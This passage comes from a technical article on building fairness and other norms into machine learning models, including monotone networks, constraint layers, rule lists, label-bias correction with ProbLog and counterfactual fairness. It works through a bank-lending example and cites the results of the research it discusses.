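or 3 percentage points. The gap will exceed 2 points about half the time, even though the model treats the groups equally on average. The bank would need about 8,400 applicants, in the same proportions, for the observed gap to stay within 2 points 95% of the time. A policy with a 2-point tolerance therefore also has to state how many decisions each check covers.

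Training adds another source of error, because the program chooses the model that looks best on the past records. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their method exceeds the stated limit on new cases by at most an amount that shrinks as the groups grow, typically in proportion to one over the square root of a group's size. Quadrupling the records from group B halves that group's part of the error. The guarantee is weakest for the smallest group, which is often the one the norm is meant to protect.

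How well the limit holds for new people also depends on the type of model. When Detassis and colleagues tested their Adult models on new people, the disparity was 0.98 times its training level for logistic regression, 1.55 times for the neural network and 1.92 times for the random forest. Accuracy hardly changed, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed. They also trained a much more flexible random forest on labels they had changed once to meet the limit. It met the limit on the training data, but its disparity on new people was 4.2 times as high, which would restore most of the original disparity. The forest had memorised which individuals to favour instead of learning a rule that applied to others. The copying model would have the same weakness if the bank relabelled 80 people and trained it again.

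All of these guarantees depend on new applicants coming from the same population as the old ones. If the bank opens branches in a new district or a recession changes who applies, the old cut-offs may no longer produce equal rates, and the bank will have to measure the gap again and reset them.

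## Building the norm into the structure of the model

A model trained with penalties or adjusted labels could still break a norm on the bank's next applicant. The alternative is to train only within a family of models that cannot break the norm. KBANN, an early attempt from 1989, turned hand-written rules into the neurons and connections of a network, but Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, note that further training often corrupted the original rules. The norm is guaranteed only if the model's structure satisfies it whatever values training gives the weights.

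### Scores that can only move one way

Under the repayment norm, a better record never lowers the score. A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed curve called an activation function, and repeats this over several layers. If no weight is negative and the activation function never falls as its input rises, then raising an input cannot lower any value in the first layer, or in any later layer, including the final score. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof of this. To keep each weight non-negative, its program trains an unrestricted number and uses its square as the weight, so training can proceed as usual.

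The bank needs this only for some inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a design by Runje and Shankaranarayana in which the user marks each input as increasing, decreasing or free. These marks determine the restrictions on the weights.

Non-negative weights can also rule out curves that obey the norm. With ReLU, a common activation function that is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, a network with non-negative weights can represent curves that get steeper but not curves that level off (before any final conversion into a probability). The bank would probably want a curve that levels off, since it learns more from a second year of on-time payments than from a tenth. Runje and Shankaranarayana solve this by mixing three versions of the activation function, all non-decreasing. Older activation functions with an upper limit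 do level off, but according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), a poor starting point can then leave training with almost no signal to follow.

A *lattice* model avoids weights of this kind. It stores a value for each point on a grid and interpolates between them, so training only has to keep neighbouring values in order. Suppose that after one training step the values for zero, one and two missed payments are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.31. Two missed payments would then score higher than one. The program replaces the last two values with their average, 0.28, which is the smallest correction that restores the order.

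In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) used ordered curves like this, one per input, to impose ethical rules. They call the approach deontological because it restricts how a model may respond to each person's attributes, regardless of the results across groups. They tested it on three data sets.

- **Law school.** The models predicted which of 27,234 students would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, an admissions test. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, an ordinary neural network favoured a grade average of 2.7 over one of 3.5.
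- **Credit default.** The data covered 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. An unconstrained model gave people who were five or six months behind on their bills a lower risk than people who were two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were three or more months behind, so the model had fitted noise.
- **School funding.** The models ranked 619,327 funding requests from teachers on the website DonorsChoose. The norm was to favour poorer schools and projects that reach more students, other things equal.

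The table compares the same type of model with and without the constraints. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Test result without constraints | Test result with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 2 | 2 | 94.89% accuracy | 94.97% accuracy |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% accuracy | 81.60% accuracy |
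| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% accuracy | 80.86% accuracy |
| School funding | 2 | 2 | 0.517 AUC | 0.518 AUC |
| School funding | 28 | 2 | 0.746 AUC | 0.746 AUC |

Wang and Gupta attribute the one clear loss in accuracy, 1.2 percentage points on credit default, to randomness in the sample, but this is doubtful. The test set held about 6,000 people, so the constrained model made about 70 more mistakes. Assuming both models were tested on the same people, chance would easily explain that difference only if their predictions differed for more than 1,000 of them.

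*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) reports a larger comparison that included the same Taiwanese data. It used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can enforce monotonicity by rejecting any split that breaks the order. Across five credit data sets and three software libraries, the constraints reduced AUC by between almost zero and 2.9%. The reduction was typically below 0.2% on large data sets and 2–3% on smaller ones with many constrained features.

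These figures measure the accuracy lost when monotonicity is treated as social knowledge. Koklev constrained a feature only if both economic reasoning and the evidence supported a direction. A bank that treats the repayment rule as a norm would also constrain features where the data support the opposite direction, which should reduce accuracy more.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, objects to this kind of comparison. Once a bank has adopted the norm, it cannot use a model that violates it, however accurate, so the useful comparison is between models that comply. Tan adds that much credit scoring can already comply without extra measures, because lenders summarise a borrower's history in figures such as the average and highest balance, which never fall when a monthly balance rises, and feed them to trees that never lower the predicted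 risk when a summary rises.

One badly chosen summary breaks this chain. Suppose the bank's model also uses the share of missed payments that the applicant settled within a month. Missing another payment and settling it quickly can raise that share, so the applicant's score could rise even though the model is monotone in every input. The guarantee holds only when all other inputs stay fixed, but another missed payment also changes the share.

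Tan's own design, a network that processes the history month by month, has the opposite problem of excluding too much. In tests on simulated data, it reproduced many standard summaries almost perfectly. But its rank correlation was 0.924 with the longest unbroken run of high balances and 0.628 with a measure of one early period, although both measures are monotone. Adding a dedicated feature for each measure raised both correlations to 1.

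### Output layers that exclude forbidden combinations

The review norm forbids a combination of outputs: refusal without review. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, proposed a final layer that gives every forbidden combination a probability of exactly zero. It takes the network's probability $q$ for each combination $y$, multiplies it by 1 if the rule permits $y$ and by 0 if it does not, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

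$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, c(x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\, c(x, y).$$

If we treat the earlier applicant's refusal output of 0.9 and review output of 0.2 as independent, the permitted combinations have a total probability of $Z = 0.28$. The semantic loss is calculated from the same number.

| Outcome | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with review | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.28 = 0.64 |
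| Refuse without review | 0.72 | 0 |
| Approve with review | 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.28 = 0.07 |
| Approve without review | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.29 |

Two independent outputs could not express the last column. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove that independent outputs can satisfy a rule for certain only if the network is certain about enough of them to guarantee that the rule holds. For the review norm, the network would have to be certain either that it will not refuse or that the file will get a review. Training on the rule therefore pushes such a network towards overconfidence, even when the evidence leaves several permitted outcomes open.

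Removing a combination also raises the probability of approval. In the table, the chance of refusal falls from 90% to 64%. If the review output had been 0.02 instead of 0.2, approval without review would have had a probability of 83%, and the bank would have lent to someone whom the network had given a 90% chance of refusal. If the layer is in place during training, the network can adjust to it because the loss applies to the rescaled probabilities. A bank that adds the layer to a trained model should check which decisions change.

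Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid and sushi tasks from the semantic loss research and added a harder one, finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft II. In the table, "valid" means the answer obeys the rule and "correct" means it matches the recorded answer exactly.

| Task | Network alone: valid / correct | With semantic loss | With the layer |
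|---|---|---|---|
| Paths on a small grid | 7.0% / 5.6% | 75.2% / 28.5% | 100% / 37.6% |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7% / 1.0% | 69.8% / 15.0% | 100% / 20.8% |
| Warcraft routes | 56.9% / 55.0% | 61.2% / 59.4% | 100% / 78.2% |

The layer improved both correctness and validity, but valid answers were often wrong. On the small grid, 62% of answers were valid paths but not the correct one.

Like the semantic loss, the semantic probabilistic layer needs a compact circuit for the rule. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) gave each method five seconds per training example, and the semantic probabilistic layer exceeded this limit on 30-by-30 maps. Their own layer, CASPER, always produced a valid route, but only 12% of its routes were the lowest-cost ones. Without a layer, 6% of routes were valid and 5% were the lowest-cost ones.

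CASPER is faster because it decides the outputs one at a time, in an order that the user chooses. At each step it picks the value that the network scores highest among those the rule still allows. In the bank example, the order determines who gets a loan. If CASPER first decides whether to refuse the loan, the applicant above is refused, and the rule then requires a review. If it first decides whether to require a review, it follows the network's preference for no review, and the rule then forces an approval. The bank should put the refusal decision first, but the norm doesn't specify the order.

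Konathala and colleagues also trained a network with the layer and then removed it. On 12-by-12 maps, 60.5% of its routes were valid, compared with 62.5% for a network that had never had the layer. The guarantee therefore holds only while the layer is in place, and even then it covers only the model's output. The bank still has to make sure somebody carries out the review.

### Rules that people can read and edit

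Many more people can read a short list of if-then rules than a circuit. In *Fairness-Aware Knowledge Distillation via Symbolic Knowledge Extractors*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2026) trained four opaque models on the Adult census data and extracted rule lists that imitated them. One list began by predicting a high income for well-educated men and a low income for equally well-educated women.

The flaw in those two rules is easy to see but awkward to fix by hand. Deleting both means that whichever rule comes next may apply to the people they covered. Deleting only the condition on sex leaves two rules that make opposite predictions for the same people. Sabbatini and Calegari therefore prevent the extraction program from using sex at all. The new list predicts a low income for people who have less education or are 34 or younger, and a high income for everyone else.

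| Model | Accuracy | Predictions that change if recorded sex changes | Women's favourable rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opaque model | 83.6% | 46% | 0.07 |
| Ordinary rule list | 81.1% | 57% | 0.03 |
| Rule list without sex | 78.9% | 0% | 0.71 |

The zero is guaranteed because a rule cannot depend on something it does not mention. But this guarantee does not cover proxies, and none of the 16 restricted lists for these data reached the four-fifths ratio of 0.8. A chart in the paper implies a ratio of 0.90 for the list in the table, so the exact gap is uncertain. Readers can also notice the rule about age in the list and object to it.

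Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, let people fix part of a rule and leave the rest to training. The bank could write

$$\text{Refuse} = \text{Reviewed} \wedge [\text{High debt},\ \text{Missed payments},\ \text{Low income}],$$

where the square brackets tell training to choose one of the conditions, and "Reviewed" is an input that records whether a person has looked at the file. Whichever condition training picks, the model cannot refuse an applicant whose file nobody has reviewed.

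The extracted rule makes exactly the same decisions as the trained model. During training, "and" takes the lower of two degrees of truth and "or" takes the higher, so rounding at 0.5 gives the same result before or after the calculation. For example, if two parts have degrees of 0.7 and 0.6, both round to true, and so does the lower value, 0.6. Multiplying them would give 0.42, which rounds to false. Sabbatini and Calegari's lists only approximate the models they came from, so a bank that wants to rely on a list has to make its decisions with the list itself.

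### Translating norms into formulas automatically

Writing the formula usually takes an expert. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write it from a description in ordinary English. Their benchmark has 18 tasks, including sudoku and driving decisions. They told the language model what each variable meant and let it correct syntax errors. They then used an F1 score to compare the combinations of values its formula permits with those an expert's formula permits. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

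| Language model | Average F1 | Formulas with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 7.8% |
| gemma4-31b | 0.71 | 3.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 0.66 | 14.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.37 | 30.6% |
| gemma3-27b | 0.04 | 55.6% |

The best model scored 0.96 on a set of logic puzzles but only 0.32 on a set of combinatorial problems. More detailed descriptions raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46, and asking for Python code usually worked better than asking for logic directly. All the models were open-weight, so the strongest current systems may do better.

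F1 is a poor measure of whether a norm has been translated correctly into a formula. The review norm permits three of the four combinations of refusal and review. A formula that permits all four forbids nothing, yet its F1 is 0.86. A formula that requires a review exactly when the bank refuses has a lower F1, 0.80, because it also forbids approving anyone after a review. Reviews would then be pointless, since a reviewer could never overturn a refusal.

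Bortolotti and colleagues then built the formulas into semantic probabilistic layers, using the settings that had worked best. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks and an exactly correct one for 16, while one smaller model failed on six tasks and another on seven. On the Warcraft maps, one formula permitted 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have, but this barely affected the predictions. The researchers suggest the network learned from the data to avoid the extra combinations.

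That helps little when past decisions violate the norm. If officers often refused people without review, the network would learn from the data to use the combination that the formula mistakenly allows. The bank should therefore check the formula itself, which for the review norm means reading a table with four rows.

### Which norms a structure can guarantee

A model that assesses one applicant at a time can guarantee a norm if a violation would show up in one applicant's outputs or in a comparison between two applicants. The review and repayment norms meet this condition. So does individual fairness once someone has chosen how to measure the distance between applicants, because limiting the size of a network's weights also limits how fast its score can change.

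Equal approval rates fail the test. Suppose a model approves everyone with record $x$ and refuses everyone with record $x'$. If all of group A has record $x$ and all of group B has record $x'$, the approval rates are 100% and 0%. Only a model that gives everyone the same chance of a loan produces equal rates in every possible population. The bank could instead wait for a batch of applications, rank each group separately and approve the top 70% of each. That guarantees equal rates in the batch, but makes each applicant's result depend on who else applied.

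Wang and Gupta prove a weaker link between the two kinds of norm. Suppose a model never treats an applicant in group B worse than one in group A with the same record, and no record is more than $C$ times as common in group A as in group B. Then group A's approval rate is at most $C$ times group B's. If 70% of the bank's applicants in group A and 50% in group B have good records, and the rest have poor ones, $C$ is 0.70/0.50 = 1.4. The copying model, which approves everyone with a good record, reaches this limit. If only 35% of group B's applicants at a new branch had good records, the limit would rise to 2, although the model would still treat people with the same record alike.

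In practice, monotonicity can reduce gaps between groups, but it doesn't guarantee how small they will be. On the school funding data, the largest advantage of a group of better-off schools over a group of poorer ones fell from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two inputs, and from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28 inputs. Conversely, a model with exactly equal rates across groups can still violate monotonicity by any amount.

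### When a learned concept has the wrong meaning

A rule is reasonably clear when it refers to a recorded fact, such as the number of missed payments. But a network may have to learn a concept such as "qualified" from scanned documents, with only the final decisions as labels. It can then satisfy the rule and get every decision right while learning the wrong meaning for the concept. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*, and Marconato and colleagues developed much of the theory in 2023.

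Suppose the bank's network learns two concepts, "qualified" and "papers complete", and a fixed rule approves an applicant if and only if both are true. Because the rule treats the two concepts identically, the network can swap them.

| Truth about the applicant | Applicants | Decision | What the network reports after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, papers complete | 620 | Approve | Qualified, papers complete |
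| Qualified, papers incomplete | 100 | Refuse | Not qualified, papers complete |
| Not qualified, papers complete | 160 | Refuse | Qualified, papers incomplete |
| Not qualified, papers incomplete | 120 | Refuse | Not qualified, papers incomplete |

All 1,000 decisions are right, but the network's concept "qualified" is wrong for 260 people. The bank then adds a norm requiring it to write to qualified applicants with incomplete papers before refusing them. The letters go to 160 unqualified people with complete papers, and the 100 people the norm is meant to help get none. An audit that relied on the network's concepts would find full compliance.

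*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states the condition as $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$, where $\beta$ turns concepts $c$ into a decision and $\alpha$ changes what the concepts mean. When this holds, the data cannot reveal the change. In the example, three combinations lead to refusal, and for each one, the network could report any of the three. That gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ readings that fit every decision, only one of which is correct. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this problem from vacuous satisfaction, where the rule's condition is never true.

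Training on more decisions of the same kind does not help, because all 27 readings predict them equally well. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and proposes checking whether the rules allow exactly one reading. The bank could break some of the symmetry by also training on records of who should have received a letter. This would separate qualified applicants with incomplete papers from the other refusals and cut the number of readings from 27 to 4.

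Labelling some concepts directly is more reliable. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, covers this remedy first. In principle, the bank needs only three labelled applicants, one from each kind of refusal, to eliminate every wrong reading, but a real network makes mistakes and needs more. Labels also let the bank measure the problem. If it checked 100 random applicants, it would find about 26 wrong reports of "qualified".

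*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling needed by using prototypes, which are representative examples of each concept. It reports learning significantly better concepts from very few labels, on artificial tasks and on driving data. Its theoretical argument depends on cases of the same concept forming clusters in the network's internal representation, which may not happen if qualified applicants look very different on paper.

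Without labels, the network's output should at least be uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over the readings that fit the data equally well. The bank could then send uncertain files to a person. But networks with independent outputs tend to settle on one reading, even though the data don't favor it.

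Labels help only if they are right. If the bank asks its loan officers who is qualified, they will probably name the same 200 people in group B as before and leave out the 80 they marked down who would have repaid. The network would then learn the officers' definition of "qualified" and fully satisfy the rule using that definition.

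## Modelling how unfair treatment shaped the data

A bank that distrusts its officers' marks can describe how the records became unfair and train the model to infer what they would otherwise have shown, instead of restricting the model's outputs. The statement "Officers marked down 80 of the 280 creditworthy people in group B" is social knowledge rather than a norm, because it is either true or false. If it is true, a model that corrects for it may treat the two groups alike even though nobody required it to.

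### Three ways for records to be unfair

In ProbLog4Fairness, the main example of this approach, Adriaensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bias, including label bias and measurement bias. With *label bias*, the features are right but the labels are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. With *measurement bias*, a recorded feature reflects the real one less accurately for one group. For example, "days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave.

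Records can be accurate and still carry *historical bias*, because past discrimination changed the facts they describe. People whom employers shut out of good jobs earn less and actually default on loans more often. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) stresses that this happens even with perfect measurement and sampling. Its example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Knowing that figure isn't enough to decide whether the search results should match it.

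Correcting label or measurement bias should bring a model closer to the truth, but correcting historical bias moves its predictions away from what will probably happen and towards what would happen in a fairer world. If an applicant earns little because of discrimination, a bank that scores her as if she earned more is applying a norm. The norm may be a good one, but the bank can't defend the score as a more accurate forecast, because her income is still low.

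*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that models cope well with random label errors but are sensitive to even modest label bias, where errors depend on group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured the effect of label bias on the Adult census data. A model trained without sex as an input identified high earners less often among women than among men, with a gap in true positive rates of 8 percentage points. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, the gap rose to 21 points. Removing every woman from the training data had the same effect. Across the study's data sets, label bias did the most damage where the other features revealed people's group.

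The study suggests that when labels are biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. This goes beyond the evidence, because the difference was smaller than the variation between runs on most of the data sets.

### Writing the bias as a program

ProbLog is a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. An extension called DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of those probabilities. For the bank, a program for label bias needs three lines:

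```
h(X)  :: creditworthy(X).
0.286 :: underrated(X) :- group_b(X).
recorded(X) :- creditworthy(X), \+ underrated(X).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", `\+` means "not", and the expression before `::` is a probability. In the first line, applicant X is creditworthy with the probability $h(X)$ that the network predicts. In the second, officers under-rate people in group B with probability 80/280, or 0.286. In the third, officers record someone as creditworthy if the person is creditworthy and the officers do not under-rate them.

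The templates in ProbLog4Fairness also allow undeserved positive marks and bias in either group. If $n$ is the probability that a creditworthy person gets a negative mark and $q$ the probability that anyone else gets a positive one, then

$$P(\text{recorded} \mid x) = h(x)(1 - n) + \big(1 - h(x)\big)\,q.$$

Training computes the ordinary log loss between this probability and the officers' mark, then passes the error back through the rules to the network. The network therefore learns to predict the hidden label, although it is trained only on the recorded one. After training, the bank drops the rules and uses $h(x)$ alone.

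If the network currently gives someone in group B a 0.7 chance of being creditworthy, the chance that she is creditworthy and under-rated is 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.2, and the chance that she is not creditworthy is 0.3. If the officers marked her down, the chance that she is creditworthy is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, so training in effect counts her as 40% creditworthy. A positive mark counts in full, because this program has no rule for undeserved positive marks.

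Suppose again that the network sees only the group. In group B, the 200 positive marks count as 200 creditworthy people and the 200 negative marks count as another 80, which makes 280 of 400, or 70%. Group A has no bias rule, so its rate stays at 420 of 600, also 70%. Both groups get the same score, even though the program has no rule requiring equal rates.

This works only if the network gives similar applicants similar scores. If it is flexible enough to memorise each person, it can reach the lowest loss by giving a score of 0 to everyone whom the officers marked down, which reproduces the copying model. The network can correct the scores of the 80 people only if they resemble applicants whom the officers approved.

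Measurement bias requires a different calculation because the network's input is wrong. Suppose a woman's file lists no steady job, and the bank estimates a 30% chance that this is an error. If the network would score her 0.8 with a steady job and 0.4 without one, her corrected score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. Adriaensen and colleagues use the same calculation for historical bias when the labels depend on the features in the same way in the actual world and in a world without discrimination. They train on the uncorrected data and correct the features only at prediction time. The 30% is then the chance that she would have had a steady job without discrimination.

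### What the records leave open

The result depends on the value 0.286, which cannot be determined from the officers' marks. The table shows what the group-only model infers about group B from the same 400 records under different assumptions.

| Assumed bias probability | Inferred creditworthy share | People under-rated | Positive marks the program predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
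| 0.1 | 56% | 22 | 50% |
| 0.286 | 70% | 80 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 133 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 200 | 50% |

Every row fits the records equally well. If the bias probability is zero, the gap between the groups in the data is justified. At 0.286 the gap disappears, and at 0.4 group B is more reliable. Statisticians call a quantity *unidentifiable* if different values of it predict exactly the same data, and more records of the same kind don't help. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore do not try to learn the bias probabilities and the network together.

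Other features can narrow the range a little. If officers approved 95% of the applicants in group B who had spotless histories, the bias probability among those applicants cannot exceed 5%, because officers rejected only 5% of them, even if all were creditworthy. But to apply that limit to the rest of the group, the bank would have to assume that officers under-rated people with untidy histories no more often, and one would expect prejudice to affect those decisions most.

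The bias probability therefore has to come from outside the records, from research on the type of decision or a sample with both the officers' marks and the true outcomes. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that a sample of about 184 people from the disadvantaged group who are known to deserve a positive label is enough to estimate it within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An error of that size would still put the bank's estimate of the creditworthy share of group B anywhere between 61% and 81%. Such a sample is also hard to collect. The bank can trace refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but they may have been better risks than the other refused applicants.

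### Tests in which the true labels are known

Adriaensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data sets of 10,000 records, adding each kind of bias at a known rate. When given the correct bias probabilities, the network was about as accurate and as fair as one trained on unbiased data. They also tested two competing methods, one that relabels the training data until the groups' rates match and one that adjusts the predictions afterwards. Both closed the gap between groups but were less accurate on the true labels.

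The methods differed more when the groups really differed in the outcome. The program removed only the part of the gap that came from bias, while the competing methods pushed the whole gap to zero. A bank that wants equal rates only because it thinks the officers were prejudiced should prefer the program's result, though one that values equal rates for their own sake might prefer no gap at all.

In another test, the true bias probability was 0.3 and the researchers varied the value they gave the program. Accuracy was highest at the correct value and fell slowly around it, so a rough estimate does little harm, but a badly wrong one hurts accuracy. These tests show that the training procedure works when the program describes the bias correctly. They don't measure how often people will write a correct program, because the same researchers chose both the bias and the rules.

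The student experiment is closer to a real case. The data cover 856 students and whether each passed an exam. Lenders and Calders had earlier primed people to be biased against male students, then asked them to guess the exam results from the students' characteristics. The guesses served as the biased labels and the exam results as the true ones. ProbLog4Fairness had a higher F1 score on the true labels than the competing methods, but it scored lower than a network trained on the true labels, probably because the guesses contained other biases that the program did not model.

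Two simpler programs had better F1 scores than the full one. One assumed that nobody had received an undeserved positive label, and the other that only one sex was affected. The full program probably scored lower because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam, too few to estimate how often annotators wrongly predicted a pass. A more detailed model of past treatment isn't necessarily better if the bank has to guess the model's parameters.

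When Adriaensen and colleagues scored the methods against the biased guesses instead of the exam results, the competing methods appeared better. Similarly, if we score against the officers' marks, the copying model does better than the wider model, which also approves the 80 under-rated people. A method that removes label bias will always lose points on biased test labels where it has corrected them, and most benchmarks have no other labels.

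The last experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Annotators had been inconsistent about whether a mouth was slightly open, and other researchers had since cleaned those labels. The errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones, and to whether the picture was blurry. Training on the clean labels gave an F1 score about 10% higher than training on the original ones, and ProbLog4Fairness achieved part of that gain without training on the clean labels. Correcting for all three attributes worked much better than correcting for one. For both the students and the photographs, the bias probabilities came from data with the true labels. A bank would have true labels only for a small sample, if at all.

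### Assuming equal rates and learning the bias

Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020) reverse the assumption in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*. They assume that a hidden fair label is equally common in both groups, and learn from the data how often each group's recorded labels differ from it. Their method, FairPC, uses *probabilistic circuits*, which are networks of sums and products that can calculate exact probabilities quickly.

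The bank cannot tell who was treated wrongly just by assuming equal rates. Its records are compatible with a fair rate of 70%, with 80 people under-rated in group B, but also with 50%, with 120 people over-rated in group A, or 62%, with 48 people over-rated in group A and 48 under-rated in group B. The method therefore also uses the other features, which requires assuming that, among people with the same group and the same fair label, the recorded label does not depend on anything else about them. Without this assumption, the model could fit the data just as well with a fair label unrelated to every feature.

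Even then, two opposite solutions fit equally well, because swapping "creditworthy" and "not creditworthy" in all the hidden labels leaves the records unchanged. To deal with this, Choi and colleagues start training from the assumption that the recorded labels are fair, then let training move away from that assumption.

Choi and colleagues tested FairPC on artificial data in which 30% of people belonged to a minority. People who deserved a positive label received one 80% of the time in the minority and 90% in the majority. People who did not deserve one received it 10% and 40% of the time, respectively. FairPC's accuracy on the fair labels was about 17 percentage points higher than that of FairLR, a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. The artificial data satisfied FairPC's assumptions, so the result shows how much a correct model of the bias can add to a constraint on the output.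 Choi and colleagues also cite a supporting theoretical result by Blum and Stangl that training under demographic parity on labels biased against one group does not in general recover the best classifier.

Of the four probabilistic models compared, FairPC had the smallest gap between groups on the COMPAS and Adult data, where nobody knows the fair labels. Its predictions also stayed close to the recorded labels. The German credit dataset was too small to distinguish the methods.

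A bank's choice between the two approaches depends on which assumption it is more confident in. ProbLog4Fairness needs a figure for the officers' bias and does not require the groups' rates to be equal. FairPC needs the assumption that the groups are equally creditworthy, which resembles the equal-rates norm but is a claim about people that could be false.

### Following a protected attribute through a causal model

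Both methods describe how labels came to be wrong, but a *causal graph* can describe more of the history behind the data. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects, for example from group to employment and from employment to income. A full causal model adds an equation for each variable and background factors for whatever the graph leaves out.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used such models to define the norm of that name, under which a person's prediction would be the same had their protected attribute been different. Working out the counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose the bank believes that employers pay people in group B €6,000 a year less than they would otherwise earn:

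$$\text{income} = 40{,}000 + e - 6{,}000 \cdot [\text{group B}],$$

where $e$ covers everything else that affects a person's pay. An applicant in group B earns €38,000. The first step infers her background factor, $e = 4{,}000$. The second changes her group to A in the equation, and the third recalculates her income, which becomes €44,000. A model that scores her on income would treat the two versions of her differently. A model that scores her on $e$ would not. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the protected attribute does not affect.

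One of their examples shows how deleting the attribute can cause the problem. An insurer knows that aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, adding ethnicity to the inputs removes the unfairness, because the regression can then separate the group's taste for red from the preference that indicates aggression.

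The definition also covers historical bias. If discrimination in hiring makes people in group B default on loans more often, even a perfect forecast of default violates counterfactual fairness, because some of those people would have repaid had they belonged to group A.

Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, admission test scores, race and sex. They believed race and sex had affected every score, so a fair model could not use any of the scores directly. One fair model inferred a hidden variable called "knowledge" that influenced all the scores. Another used only the part of each score that race and sex did not explain.

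| Model | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Unexplained part of each score | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models were only slightly less accurate than the others. The difference is hard to interpret because the errors were measured against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues considered biased.

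### Training on counterfactual pairs

A bank rarely knows the equations of a causal model, but it may be able to draw its graph. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025) start from a partial graph and use a generative neural network to estimate a counterfactual version of each person. They then train a Logic Tensor Network, which turns logical statements into a loss, with the axiom that a person and their counterfactual receive the same prediction. In another version, they state the axiom separately for each subgroup, such as Black women.

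The table compares these with a network trained only on the labels and with an ordinary network that was also trained on the counterfactuals. The first number in each cell is accuracy, or squared error for the law school data. The second is the average squared difference between the predictions for a person and their counterfactual, so 0 is ideal.

| Data | Labels only | One axiom | Axiom per subgroup | Counterfactuals as extra examples |
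|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78.2% / 0.160 | 75.8% / 0.065 | 81.2% / 0.055 | 82.5% / 0.074 |
| COMPAS | 67.1% / 0.156 | 67.5% / 0.047 | 65.1% / 0.045 | 66.1% / 0.072 |
| Law school | 0.767 / 0.096 | 0.782 / 0.003 | 0.796 / 0.001 | 0.771 / 0.012 |

The axioms clearly reduced the differences on all three data sets. On Adult, though, the version with one axiom was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would also make every difference zero. Adding the counterfactuals to the training data is simpler. It gave most of the benefit and was the most accurate of the four on Adult.

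The test also used counterfactuals from the same generator and assumed graph as the training. If the graph is wrong, a model can score well while treating people unfairly. Heilmann and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that methods tend to do better on counterfactuals they generated themselves.

They also searched for unwelcome explanations of a refusal, such as "you would have had a better result at a different age". On the COMPAS data, changing age would have reversed an unfavourable prediction more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Adding an axiom that made age irrelevant for Black defendants reduced the counterfactual difference from 0.047 to 0.032, but accuracy fell from 67.5% to 64.5% and explanations based on the number of earlier offences became more unbalanced. In a single run on the Adult data, adding three such axioms one after another raised the difference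 for the worst-affected subgroup from 0.073 to 0.139, even though the average difference fell.

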